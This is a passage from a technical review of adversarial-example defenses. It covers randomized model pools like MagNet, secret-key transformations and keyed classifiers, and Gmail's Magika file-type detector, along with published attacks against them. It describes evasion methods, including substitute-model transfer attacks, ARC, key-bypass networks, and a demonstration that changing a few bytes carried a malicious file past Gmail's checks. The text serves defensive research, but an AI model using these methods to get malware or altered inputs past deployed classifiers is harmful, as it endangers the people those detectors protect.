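Without the limit on distance from the original image, an attacker could replace the image with an ordinary picture of another class, which nearly every model would assign to that class. Random choice therefore can't rule out an attack that works on the whole pool, but it may force the attacker to distort the image more.

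### Separate and overlapping error regions

The two-pixel images from earlier sections show both possibilities. The attacker starts from the "light" image (0.6, 0.6), and the classifier's score is 3a − b − 1. One reformer sets both pixels to 2a − b, which makes the score 4a − 2b − 1. The other sets both to 2b − a, which makes the score 4b − 2a − 1.

An attacker who may move the image by at most 0.1 can easily fool either reformer alone. An image just past (0.56, 0.62) fools the 2a − b reformer, and one just past (0.62, 0.56) fools the 2b − a reformer, both at a distance of about 0.045. But the nearest image that fools both lies just past (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.141, which is outside the limit. A coin flip between the reformers therefore has an expected accuracy of 50%, compared with zero for either one alone. If the limit rises to 0.15, a single image can fool both, and the coin flip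 is no better than using either one alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, list every possible case for two models:

| What the attacker can do within the limit | Model 1 always | Model 2 always | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but not both with one image | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Fool both with one image | 0% | 0% | 0% |
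| Fool only model 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Fool only model 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Fool neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The coin flip beats both models only when the attacker can fool either of them but not both with one image.

Even then, another way of combining the models may do better. Averaging the outputs of the two reformers above gives the averaging reformer, (a + b)/2, which an attacker can't fool within a distance of 0.1, so its accuracy on this image is 100%. But Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that averaging several classifiers' logits can produce a system less robust than its worst member, whereas a random pick can never do worse than that member.

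### Repeated attempts

An image that fools one model in eight has a 12.5% chance of success. If the attacker submits it ten times and the defender picks again at random each time, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%. After 20 attempts, it is 93%.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the attacker's advantage from repeated attempts the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The paper tests it on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With fresh noise for every prediction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the number of attempts rose, even with the 100 noisy copies that the defense's designers used. When the researchers reused the same noise every time, repeating an image didn't help because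 the prediction never changed.

MagNet can pick a model at random for each image or once for a whole session. The table compares the two options for eight equally likely models, assuming that each altered image fools exactly one of them.

| Attacker's plan | New pick for every image | One pick per session |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the same image ten times | 74% | 12.5% |
| Submit eight images, one made for each model | 66% | 100% |

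Keeping one model per session stops an attacker who only repeats an image, but not one who knows the pool and prepares an image for each model in it. When one of those images succeeds, the attacker also learns which model is in use and can fool it for the rest of the session. If the defense picks a new model for every image, the attacker learns nothing about the next pick from a success. If new sessions are easy to start, though, an attacker has the same chances with ten sessions as with ten fresh picks.

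Retries matter most when attempts take little effort and carry no risk, conditions that Lucas and colleagues assume. They matter less if a system locks out users after a few suspicious inputs.

A defender can also remove the randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general method for classifiers that add random noise. The method fixes several random draws in advance and takes a majority vote over them. With a pool of eight models, a vote would always defeat an image that fools only one, however often the attacker submitted it. But an image that fools five would always succeed, while a random pick would still stop it three times in eight. The vote also requires running all eight models on every image.

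### The game-theoretic case for random choice

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat defense as a game. The defender chooses a classifier, and an attacker who knows it chooses how to move each image within a distance limit. The game also penalizes the attacker for either the share of images altered or the average distance moved.

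Because of this penalty, the best attack alters only images close enough to the border for the attack to work. The defender's best reply is to relabel the zone where the altered images end up, but this creates a new border with new images to attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no deterministic classifier and attack are each the best reply to the other, so the process never settles.

They then show how to improve on any deterministic classifier h₁. The defender finds the best attack on h₁ and the classifier h₂ that is the best reply to this attack, then picks h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. If α is below 1 but large enough, the mixture does strictly better than h₁ alone against the best attack on each. (The exact condition is that α exceeds both λ and 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price of altering images.)

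A small illustrated example shows the trade-off. Eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Adversarial training prevents five of them but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. With an equal mixture, six of the original attacks succeed only half the time, and three new attacks also succeed half the time, so an average of 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

The proof assumes two classes, an attacker who is penalized for changing inputs and doesn't randomize, and an h₂ that is exactly the best reply to attacks on h₁. The improvement it guarantees could be tiny. The proof also builds a different mixture for each h₁, so some other deterministic classifier might still beat that mixture. MagNet's pool doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, because Meng and Chen didn't train any autoencoder as a reply to attacks on another.

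*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the theory to attackers who also randomize. In that game there is always an approximate equilibrium, a pair of random strategies where neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by switching. This is a good reason to consider random defenses, but it doesn't mean that choosing at random from an arbitrary pool is a good defense.

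### Attacks that miss existing examples

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first network adversarially and the second on adversarial examples made against the first, then used the second 20% of the time. The attack on the mixture used both networks and the exact probability of choosing each, and tried to maximize their average loss. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On ordinary images, the mixture was 80% accurate and the single network 83%.

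In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this kind of attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. For example, the gradients of the two reformers' scores above start at (4, −2) and (−2, 4), which average to (1, 1), so an attack on the average loss lowers both pixels equally. At the limit of 0.1, it reaches about (0.53, 0.53), which fools neither reformer. A researcher who relied on this attack would report 100% accuracy on the image, although the true figure is 50%. For linear models, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that each step of the attack is the same as a step against a single blended model, which may not be in the pool.

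Their own attack, ARC, goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the defender is most likely to pick. For each model, it estimates the nearest border, changes the image enough in that direction to cross it, then rescales the total change to stay within the limit. It keeps the new change only if expected accuracy doesn't rise. ARC treats each neural network as linear near the current image and repeats the procedure in small steps. If all the models are linear and label the original image correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists, though not necessarily the one that fools the most models.

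Dbouk and Shanbhag trained pairs of networks using Pinot and colleagues' method, then tested them against both attacks. The table gives accuracy when the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Single adversarially trained network | Random pair, average-loss attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
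| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, the random pair did worse than the single network on all four datasets, and with five network designs on CIFAR-10. Running the average-loss attack from ten random starting points didn't help, which suggests that the problem was its objective rather than too short a search. When the researchers varied the probabilities, the best choice under ARC was always to use the first network.

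Another of their tests resembles MagNet's transfer experiment more closely. It used three networks trained with DVERGE, which gives each model different fragile features. Each network resisted about 87% of the examples made on the others. If no altered image could fool more than one network, a random pick would be at least 67% accurate. The measured accuracy was 43.36% under the average-loss attack and 14.88% under ARC. Many images must therefore have had altered versions that fooled two or three networks at once, even though examples made on one network rarely transferred.

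*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) proves that finding the best attack on a pool is NP-hard in general if the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even when every classifier is linear. This gives some support to Meng and Chen's expectation that larger pools are harder to attack. But the proof concerns the optimal attack in the worst case, and an attacker usually needs only a good one. ARC doesn't guarantee the optimal attack, yet it was enough to remove the reported gains.

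### When random selection helps

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a random choice between two models beats both of them. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' adversarial risks, which are their error rates under the best attack within the limit. Let s be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model but not both at once. Random choice helps only if

s > |η₁ − η₂|

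If s is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂, the defender's best strategy is an equal coin flip, with a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − s). Otherwise the defender should always use the better model. For example, if the risks are 50% and 54%, the coin flip helps only if s is above 4%. With s = 10%, it lowers the risk to 47%.

The theory also explains why the earlier gains disappeared. The second network in Pinot and colleagues' mixture had no robustness, so its risk was 100%. A random choice between two models can't have a risk below half that of the worse model unless the better model's own risk is below that level. The other network alone had a risk above 50% on CIFAR-10, so no mixture of the two could be more than 50% accurate under the best attack. The reported accuracies of 55% and 61% were above this limit, so the attack used to measure them must have missed adversarial examples.

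If the models in a larger pool have risks η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on, from lowest to highest, the risk of a random choice is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on, and at most the risk of the worst model. If an attacker can always fool each of eight models individually, as in MagNet's white-box test, a random choice can be at most 87.5% accurate. It reaches that level only if no altered image fools two models.

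Random choice works better when every model is robust on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, adds models one at a time and trains each new one on attacks against the whole random pool, including itself. On CIFAR-10, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 was 41.99% accurate under ARC. Choosing randomly among five such networks with different starting weights raised this to 45.77%, and five BARRE networks reached 47.35%. These gains are modest, but ARC was designed to attack random pools.

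The main practical benefit of choosing at random was speed. With four networks, BARRE was 46.44% accurate and needed a quarter of the computation of a conventional ensemble, which ran all four on every image and was 46.34% accurate.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard attack on random defenses is expectation over transformation. If the defense applies a random change t to the image before classifying it, a gradient from a single draw may point in a direction that doesn't work on the next. The attacker instead follows the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

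∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

In practice, the attacker draws several random changes, averages their gradients, moves the image one step, and then draws again. With a known pool of eight, the attacker can average over all eight instead of sampling.

Athalye and colleagues used this method against a defense by Xie and colleagues that randomly resizes an image and pads its edges before classification. Xie and colleagues had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8% on ImageNet images. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible", much as Meng and Chen assumed that fooling every possible defense was infeasible. Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns during the attack and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an image as a success only if it fooled the defense on all ten draws, so the attacker didn't need retries.

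This is consistent with the results with ARC. Resized and padded versions of an image all go through the same network, so their error regions probably overlap a lot, and averaging finds the overlap. The average is misleading when the models have separate error regions, and an attacker can then try ARC as well.

### What randomness costs an informed attacker

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) measured how much harder randomness makes an informed attack. They tested three defenses on 100 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class. One defense randomly crops and rescales the image, and another adds random noise. The third, their own Randomized Squeezing, adds noise of up to δ to each pixel value and then reduces the number of color levels. They adapted the attack to each defense, using expectation over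 transformation for cropping and Randomized Squeezing.

All three defenses failed, but the attacks took longer. Without randomness, the attacker needed fewer than 20 iterations to give the target class a probability of 0.8. After 20 iterations against the random defenses, the probability was at most 0.6, and it was below 0.05 for Randomized Squeezing with δ = 0.2. Reaching 0.6 against Randomized Squeezing took about 45 iterations with δ = 0.1 and 140 with δ = 0.2.

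Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough protection where an attacker has little time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense isn't more robust because an attack takes more computation, such as ten seconds instead of one. Their argument is convincing when the attacker can prepare an image in advance, and 140 iterations is few for this kind of attack.

The increase in distortion is more important. High-confidence examples required a normalized L2 distance below 0.02 without randomness, above 0.025 with δ = 0.1 and above 0.035 with δ = 0.2. But the noise also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 68% to 61% with δ = 0.1 in the version of Randomized Squeezing that uses 16 levels per color.

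Some of the extra distortion may come from the noise itself rather than its unpredictability. Lucas and colleagues compared random defenses with versions that reused the same noise for every prediction. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally accurate under attack once each prediction used at least five noisy copies of the input. A second defense, based on a model that refines noisy images, also performed almost identically with fixed and fresh noise.

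DiffPure, which removes noise with a diffusion model, was an exception. It was 88% accurate with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, but alternating between just three patterns matched fresh noise. An attacker who knew the three patterns could average over them, so the difference may partly reflect a weakness in the attack.

Random choice may be more useful against an attacker who doesn't have the models and has to learn from their outputs. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for this case. The system trains classifiers on different subsets of the input features and uses a random selection of these classifiers for each query. The attacker sees only the predicted label and searches for the decision boundary by testing points along chosen directions. If the same input can get different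 labels, the search becomes less reliable and needs more queries. An attacker with a leaked pool can avoid this problem by computing gradients directly.

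## Which secrets a defense may rely on

Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883 that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if an enemy learns everything about it except a key. *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to adversarial examples, as does the guide by Carlini and colleagues from the same year. The guide calls it unreasonable to assume that a defender can hide how a defense works, even from an attacker who has no direct access to the model. But a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as the user of a cipher does with a key.

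Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret that a defense relies on. It must be easy to replace, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak. It must also be impossible to extract, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it from the answers. A defense may draw new random values for each input if their distribution is public. It may not add the same secret random vector to every output, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output and recover the vector.

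### MagNet's weights and its random pick

MagNet's random choice meets both conditions if the defender picks a new autoencoder for every image. If the defender keeps the same autoencoder for a whole session, the choice fails the second condition, because the system's answers can reveal which autoencoder is in use. Even picking a new one for every image gives no protection against an image that fools every autoencoder in the pool.

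The autoencoders' weights are less suitable as a secret. A defender can replace them by retraining from new random values, which is manageable for such small networks but takes much longer than generating a cipher key and requires new detector thresholds. Extraction is harder to rule out because the weights affect whether the system accepts an image and how it labels it. Every answer therefore reveals a little about them, and the MNIST reformer has only 310. Learning them this way might take a great many queries, but the guide's condition allows no leakage.

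Replacing the weights may also achieve little. If all 16 autoencoders in a pool leak and the defender trains 16 new ones in the same way, the attacker can still use the old ones as substitutes. Carlini and Wagner needed only substitutes to get past MagNet.

MagNet's failure therefore suggests a third condition that the guide doesn't list: the attacker must need the secret to succeed. A cipher meets this condition, but MagNet doesn't, because an image that fools one set of autoencoders usually fools another. A defender can test whether a system meets it by attacking a copy that has a different secret, as Carlini and Wagner advise.

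### A secret order for the pixels

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) describes a defense built around an explicit secret key, a random reordering of pixels that is the same for every image. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the reordered training images and reorders each new image the same way before classifying it. The attacker knows the design and the training images and can see the label the system gives any input, but can't see the key or any values computed inside the system.

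The key is one of about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orderings of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so guessing it is hopeless. Taran and colleagues also want each copy of a classifier, such as the one in each self-driving car, to have its own key. They reason that cryptography has no secure algorithm without a secret, and they expect defenses against white-box attackers to have few practical uses.

On MNIST, three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack caused errors on nearly every image with an ordinary classifier, but on only 9% to 15% with the keyed one. The fast gradient sign method caused errors on 92% of images with the ordinary classifier and 18% with the keyed one. The key raised the error rate on unaltered digits from 1% to 3% in the network used for the Carlini–Wagner tests. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the key raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.5% to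 11.5%, and the Carlini–Wagner attacks added at most two percentage points to that.

An attacker may not need the right key, however many keys are possible. For example, suppose a linear classifier trained on two-pixel images ends with the weights 3 and −1, and a secret key swaps the pixels. If the defender also swaps the starting weights, training on the swapped images goes through the same steps and ends with the weights −1 and 3. The two swaps cancel out, so every original image gets the same score as before, and the same attack works. Since the starting weights are random, an attacker gains nothing by knowing the key. The same holds for images of any size and for any neural network whose first layer connects every pixel to every unit.

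Taran and colleagues used convolutional networks, which look for patterns among neighboring pixels. Shuffling the pixels changes what such a network learns, but it also destroys information needed for classification. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) report in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* that a secret pixel order raised the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 21% to 47%. Summing the outputs of 25 classifiers, each with its own key, reduced the error only to 39%.

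Taran and colleagues then tried a key that distorts images less. It uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. The key flips the signs of some of the finer patterns but leaves the coarse ones unchanged, so the image stays recognizable. With 15 such classifiers, the error on CIFAR-10 was 19% for unaltered images and between 21% and 23% under the three Carlini–Wagner attacks. They acknowledge that preserving an image's local structure helps the classifier but also makes it more vulnerable to attack.

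Like Meng and Chen, they expect an attacker to have trouble fooling many components at once. But neither of their papers reports an attack on classifiers trained with made-up keys. No later attack seems to target either design, so it is unclear how well the designs would resist an attacker who trains substitutes.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018) put the key in the network's output. They give each class a secret string of bits as its signature and train the network to output these strings. The system rejects an input whose output matches no signature. On MNIST, the share of Carlini–Wagner examples that it rejected or correctly labeled fell steadily from 95.7% at a margin of 0 to 94.1% at 0.2. The test covered only this small range of margins, and the attack used the undefended network. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method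 relies on "attackers' ignorance" of the key and the last layer's parameters.

Shumailov and colleagues' Taboo Trap trains a classifier to keep its internal values within certain limits on ordinary inputs, then rejects any input that exceeds them. The key determines which values have limits and what the limits are. The check adds almost no computation, which suits cheap devices, but on MNIST it caught at most 14% of the DeepFool examples that fooled the classifier. Shumailov and colleagues accept that iterative attacks can break it and aim only to stop large-scale attacks that use little computation. They also suggest selling versions with different keys to consumers and to industry, so that examples developed on one would fail on the other, but they don't test this.

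### Keys for small blocks of pixels

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tried to keep more of the image intact in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They divide an image into small blocks, typically 4 by 4 pixels, and apply the same secret change to every block. One version shuffles the 48 color values in a block. Another inverts half of them, as in a photographic negative, and a third replaces half of them with encrypted values from a lookup table.

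AprilPyone and Kiya assume a stronger attacker than Taran and colleagues do, one who may have the classifier's weights as well as the algorithm and lacks only the key. AprilPyone and Kiya cite the guide's two conditions and say their key meets both, because they can replace it by retraining the classifier and believe that neither the training data nor the model reveals it.

One test on CIFAR-10 used a key search, which starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries at a time, and keeps each swap that makes the classifier more accurate on a batch of images. The attacker then makes adversarial examples using the best key found. In a separate test, the attacker trained a substitute classifier with a made-up key. The table gives the results for 4 by 4 blocks.

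| Secret change | Possible keys | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success after key search | Attack success with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 1.2 × 10⁶¹ | 91.8% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Inverting | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 93.4% | 77.8% | 1.5% |
| Encrypting | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 92.3% | 3.3% | 6.4% |

The key for inverting values fails the extraction condition because an attacker can find a usable approximation from the weights and some labeled images. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the search requires the weights, but their threat model allows the attacker to have them. The encrypting version has the same number of keys and resisted the search, so the difference must be how much a partly correct key helps. With shuffling or encryption, getting a few more entries right apparently improves accuracy too little to guide the search.

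The substitute attack failed against all three versions, so by this test the attacker needed the key. An attack that averaged gradients over 30 made-up keys succeeded no more than about 5% of the time. On ordinary images, the encrypting version was only about three points less accurate than an undefended classifier, which scored 95.5%. It was still 91.5% accurate against a standard iterative attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

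#### Bypassing the key

Two years later, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, defeated the shuffling version without looking for its key. The attacker keeps the defended classifier's weights fixed and puts a new trainable network in place of the secret shuffle. The attacker trains this network until the classifier correctly labels ordinary training images, then uses gradients through the new network and the classifier together to make adversarial examples and tries them on the real system.

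The classifier's accuracy fell from 97% on ordinary images to zero, both for changes of up to 8 brightness levels per value and for L2 distances of up to 0.5. The other attacks that Rusu and colleagues tried within the L2 limit left it 69% accurate, so testing with those alone would have suggested that the key was working. Taran and colleagues had argued that an attacker couldn't train this kind of bypass without seeing the output of the secret step, but Rusu and colleagues needed only the labels and the classifier's weights. Their attack doesn't apply directly to Taran and colleagues' design because that design also hides the weights.

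Rusu and colleagues tested only the shuffling version, although the method doesn't depend on what the secret step does. They also used the method against their own keyed defense, LINAC, with less success. LINAC fits a small neural network to each image and passes some of that network's internal values to the classifier. The key is a 64-bit number that sets the small network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the pixels. The correct key gave 93% accuracy, while none of 100,000 guessed keys gave more than 57%.

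LINAC's apparent strength still depended heavily on the attack. It was 82% accurate against examples made on an ordinary classifier and 76% against examples made on ten substitutes with made-up keys. Combining the examples from 23 models lowered its accuracy to 37%, and the bypass attack alone lowered it to 35%.

#### A pool of keys

AprilPyone and Kiya later accepted that adaptive attacks can bypass their defense. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), MaungMaung (the same person as AprilPyone), Echizen and Kiya propose a successor that resembles MagNet's pool. They start with a public classifier and retrain only its first and last layers on shuffled images, once for each of five keys. The system picks one of the five versions at random for each image. This time the attacker has neither the keys nor the retrained layers' weights, so the bypass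 attack would no longer be possible in its original form.

On ImageNet, the new system was 71.6% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 80.2% for the undefended classifier. It was 64.7% accurate against examples made on the public classifier and 70.1% against examples made with a guessed key. The paper lists the 2020 defense at 67% and 10% against the same two attacks, so the earlier key protected much less against an informed attacker on ImageNet than its designers' own tests had suggested.

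MaungMaung and colleagues also let the attacker prepare several versions with different keys and attack them together, as Carlini and Wagner did with autoencoders. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one version, 10.9% with three and 14.8% with five. These rates are low, but they were still rising when the test stopped. An attacker could easily make more than five versions, since each needs only one pass through the training images. Carlini and Wagner used 32 copies against MagNet. MaungMaung and colleagues acknowledge that the defense needs more testing against adaptive attacks.

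### Gmail's file-type classifier

The strongest recent case for secrecy comes from Gmail, which scans attachments for malware with specialized scanners for different file types. It chooses a scanner partly by using Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Google had published Magika as open-source software and used the same weights in Gmail, so anyone could mount a white-box attack.

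In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), including Carlini, studied this problem with the Gmail team's permission. They found that changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files, even when the files had to keep working. In one demonstration, a malicious file got past both Magika and Gmail's other checks and reached an account the researchers controlled.

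They then asked how much Google would gain by using a private version of Magika. The attacker in these tests knows the architecture and the training method, has similar training data, and can train substitutes. Only the private version's weights, its exact training data and any random choices or keys remain secret. They used 1,130 test files, ten for each of 113 file types, and a separate collection of 20 million files for training substitutes.

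#### Why retraining was not enough

The simplest private version has the same design as the public one but different weights, because training starts from different random values and uses the data in a different order. MagNet's gray-box defender has roughly this protection. Retraining helped against a weak attacker. When the attacker used a single substitute model and changed ten bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attack on the known model. As the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the attack became almost as effective as one on the private model itself.

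Nasr and colleagues tried several other ways to make the private version different:

- Changing the network's architecture made examples from one substitute transfer less often. Substitutes with a variety of architectures recovered some of the loss.
- Reading a secret selection of bytes from each file worked better at first. With up to 4,096 substitutes that each read a different selection, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could query the system needed fewer substitutes, because the answers helped to narrow down which bytes it read. This secret therefore fails the extraction condition as well.
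- Training the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's hindered an attacker who had only the public model. An attacker who trained more models in the same way overcame this too.

They also tried adversarial training, which doesn't depend on a secret. It helped until the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. Training against changes of 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 lowered it below 90%. A small loss of accuracy matters when a system scans files for millions of people.

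#### One round of encryption

The defense that worked applies part of a cipher to the file before passing it to the network. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, using a secret key and several rounds of substituting, moving and mixing the bytes. In a standard round, changing one byte of a block changes four bytes of the result. After all the rounds, the output looks random and a classifier could learn nothing from it. Nasr and colleagues therefore use only one round and train the private model on the result.

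The system encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks have identical outputs. The network can still learn the patterns that distinguish one type of file from another, though they look different under each key. Another standard way of using AES, which makes each block's output depend on the block before it, hurt accuracy too much, as did additional rounds.

To test the defense, the researchers trained 512 substitutes with different keys and starting weights and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. This attack had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. The encryption adds less than a microsecond per file. Google has deployed the defense in Gmail.

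This is much better evidence than a large number of possible keys, because it directly tests whether an attacker needs the right key. Carlini and Wagner got past MagNet almost every time using 32 substitutes, while attacks using 512 substitutes rarely fooled the keyed classifier. MagNet's autoencoders all have to produce nearly the same image, but two keyed classifiers can work on very different inputs as long as they agree on the label. Some of the gain may also come from making the search harder, since a cipher round gives gradient-based attacks little useful information. In that case, a better search method might need fewer bytes.

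The key can be replaced, but only by training a new model for it. It is less clear whether an attacker could extract the key. One round of AES is far weaker than the full cipher, and its security here depends partly on the attacker never seeing the encrypted bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system or a large number of queries can still succeed. They claim only that their defense removes the advantage an attacker gains from the public model, and they note that examples made on unrelated models might still transfer.

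### A cost to attackers or evidence of robustness

Nasr and colleagues treat secrecy as a way to make attacks require more effort. Researchers have failed to eliminate adversarial examples in more than a decade, and Gmail needs protection in the meantime. Its file-type classifier only has to be hard enough to fool that some other part of the system is easier to attack. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim for a key that rearranges a network's internal channels to protect its weights from tampering. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the paper claims only that the key increases the effort an attack requires, not that it is a cryptographic defense in its own right.

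The number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of the attacker's effort. People may notice changes to a photograph, but nobody reads the bytes of an attachment, so an attacker may be free to change hundreds of them. Nasr and colleagues found that even random changes could fool the defended model if there were enough of them. The 50-byte result shows that the defense made transfer attacks harder, but not how much time or money an attacker would need.

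Carlini and colleagues' guide deals only with white-box evaluations, which also cover weaker attackers. When a defense keeps a secret, a good result may mean that adversarial examples are rare, or only that the attacker couldn't find them. Rusu and colleagues found that the second explanation applied to LINAC. When they attacked the bypass network and the defended classifier together, accuracy fell to zero, so the classifier itself had no robustness and the hidden transformation provided all the apparent protection. They therefore don't claim that LINAC is robust.

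This difference makes some comparisons misleading. MaungMaung and colleagues list their keyed system's 64.7% accuracy in the same column as 59.6% for the best adversarially trained classifier, though they point out that the keyed system has an information advantage. The attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained classifier, while the examples used against the keyed system were made on a different model. The 64.7% figure would no longer apply if the key and the retrained layers leaked, and it does not measure how far the classifier's own accuracy can fall.

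Both views can be right about the same system. Hiding a key is reasonable for a company that can limit queries and retrain after a leak, provided it measures the protection against well-equipped attackers who have their own substitute models. But the secrecy is a poor reason to believe the underlying classifier has become more reliable. The Gmail result also may not carry over to images. Nasr and colleagues suspect their defense works because different file types have very different patterns, which survive a round of encryption. They warn that accuracy could fall on tasks with subtler patterns, as it did when Taran and colleagues shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 images.
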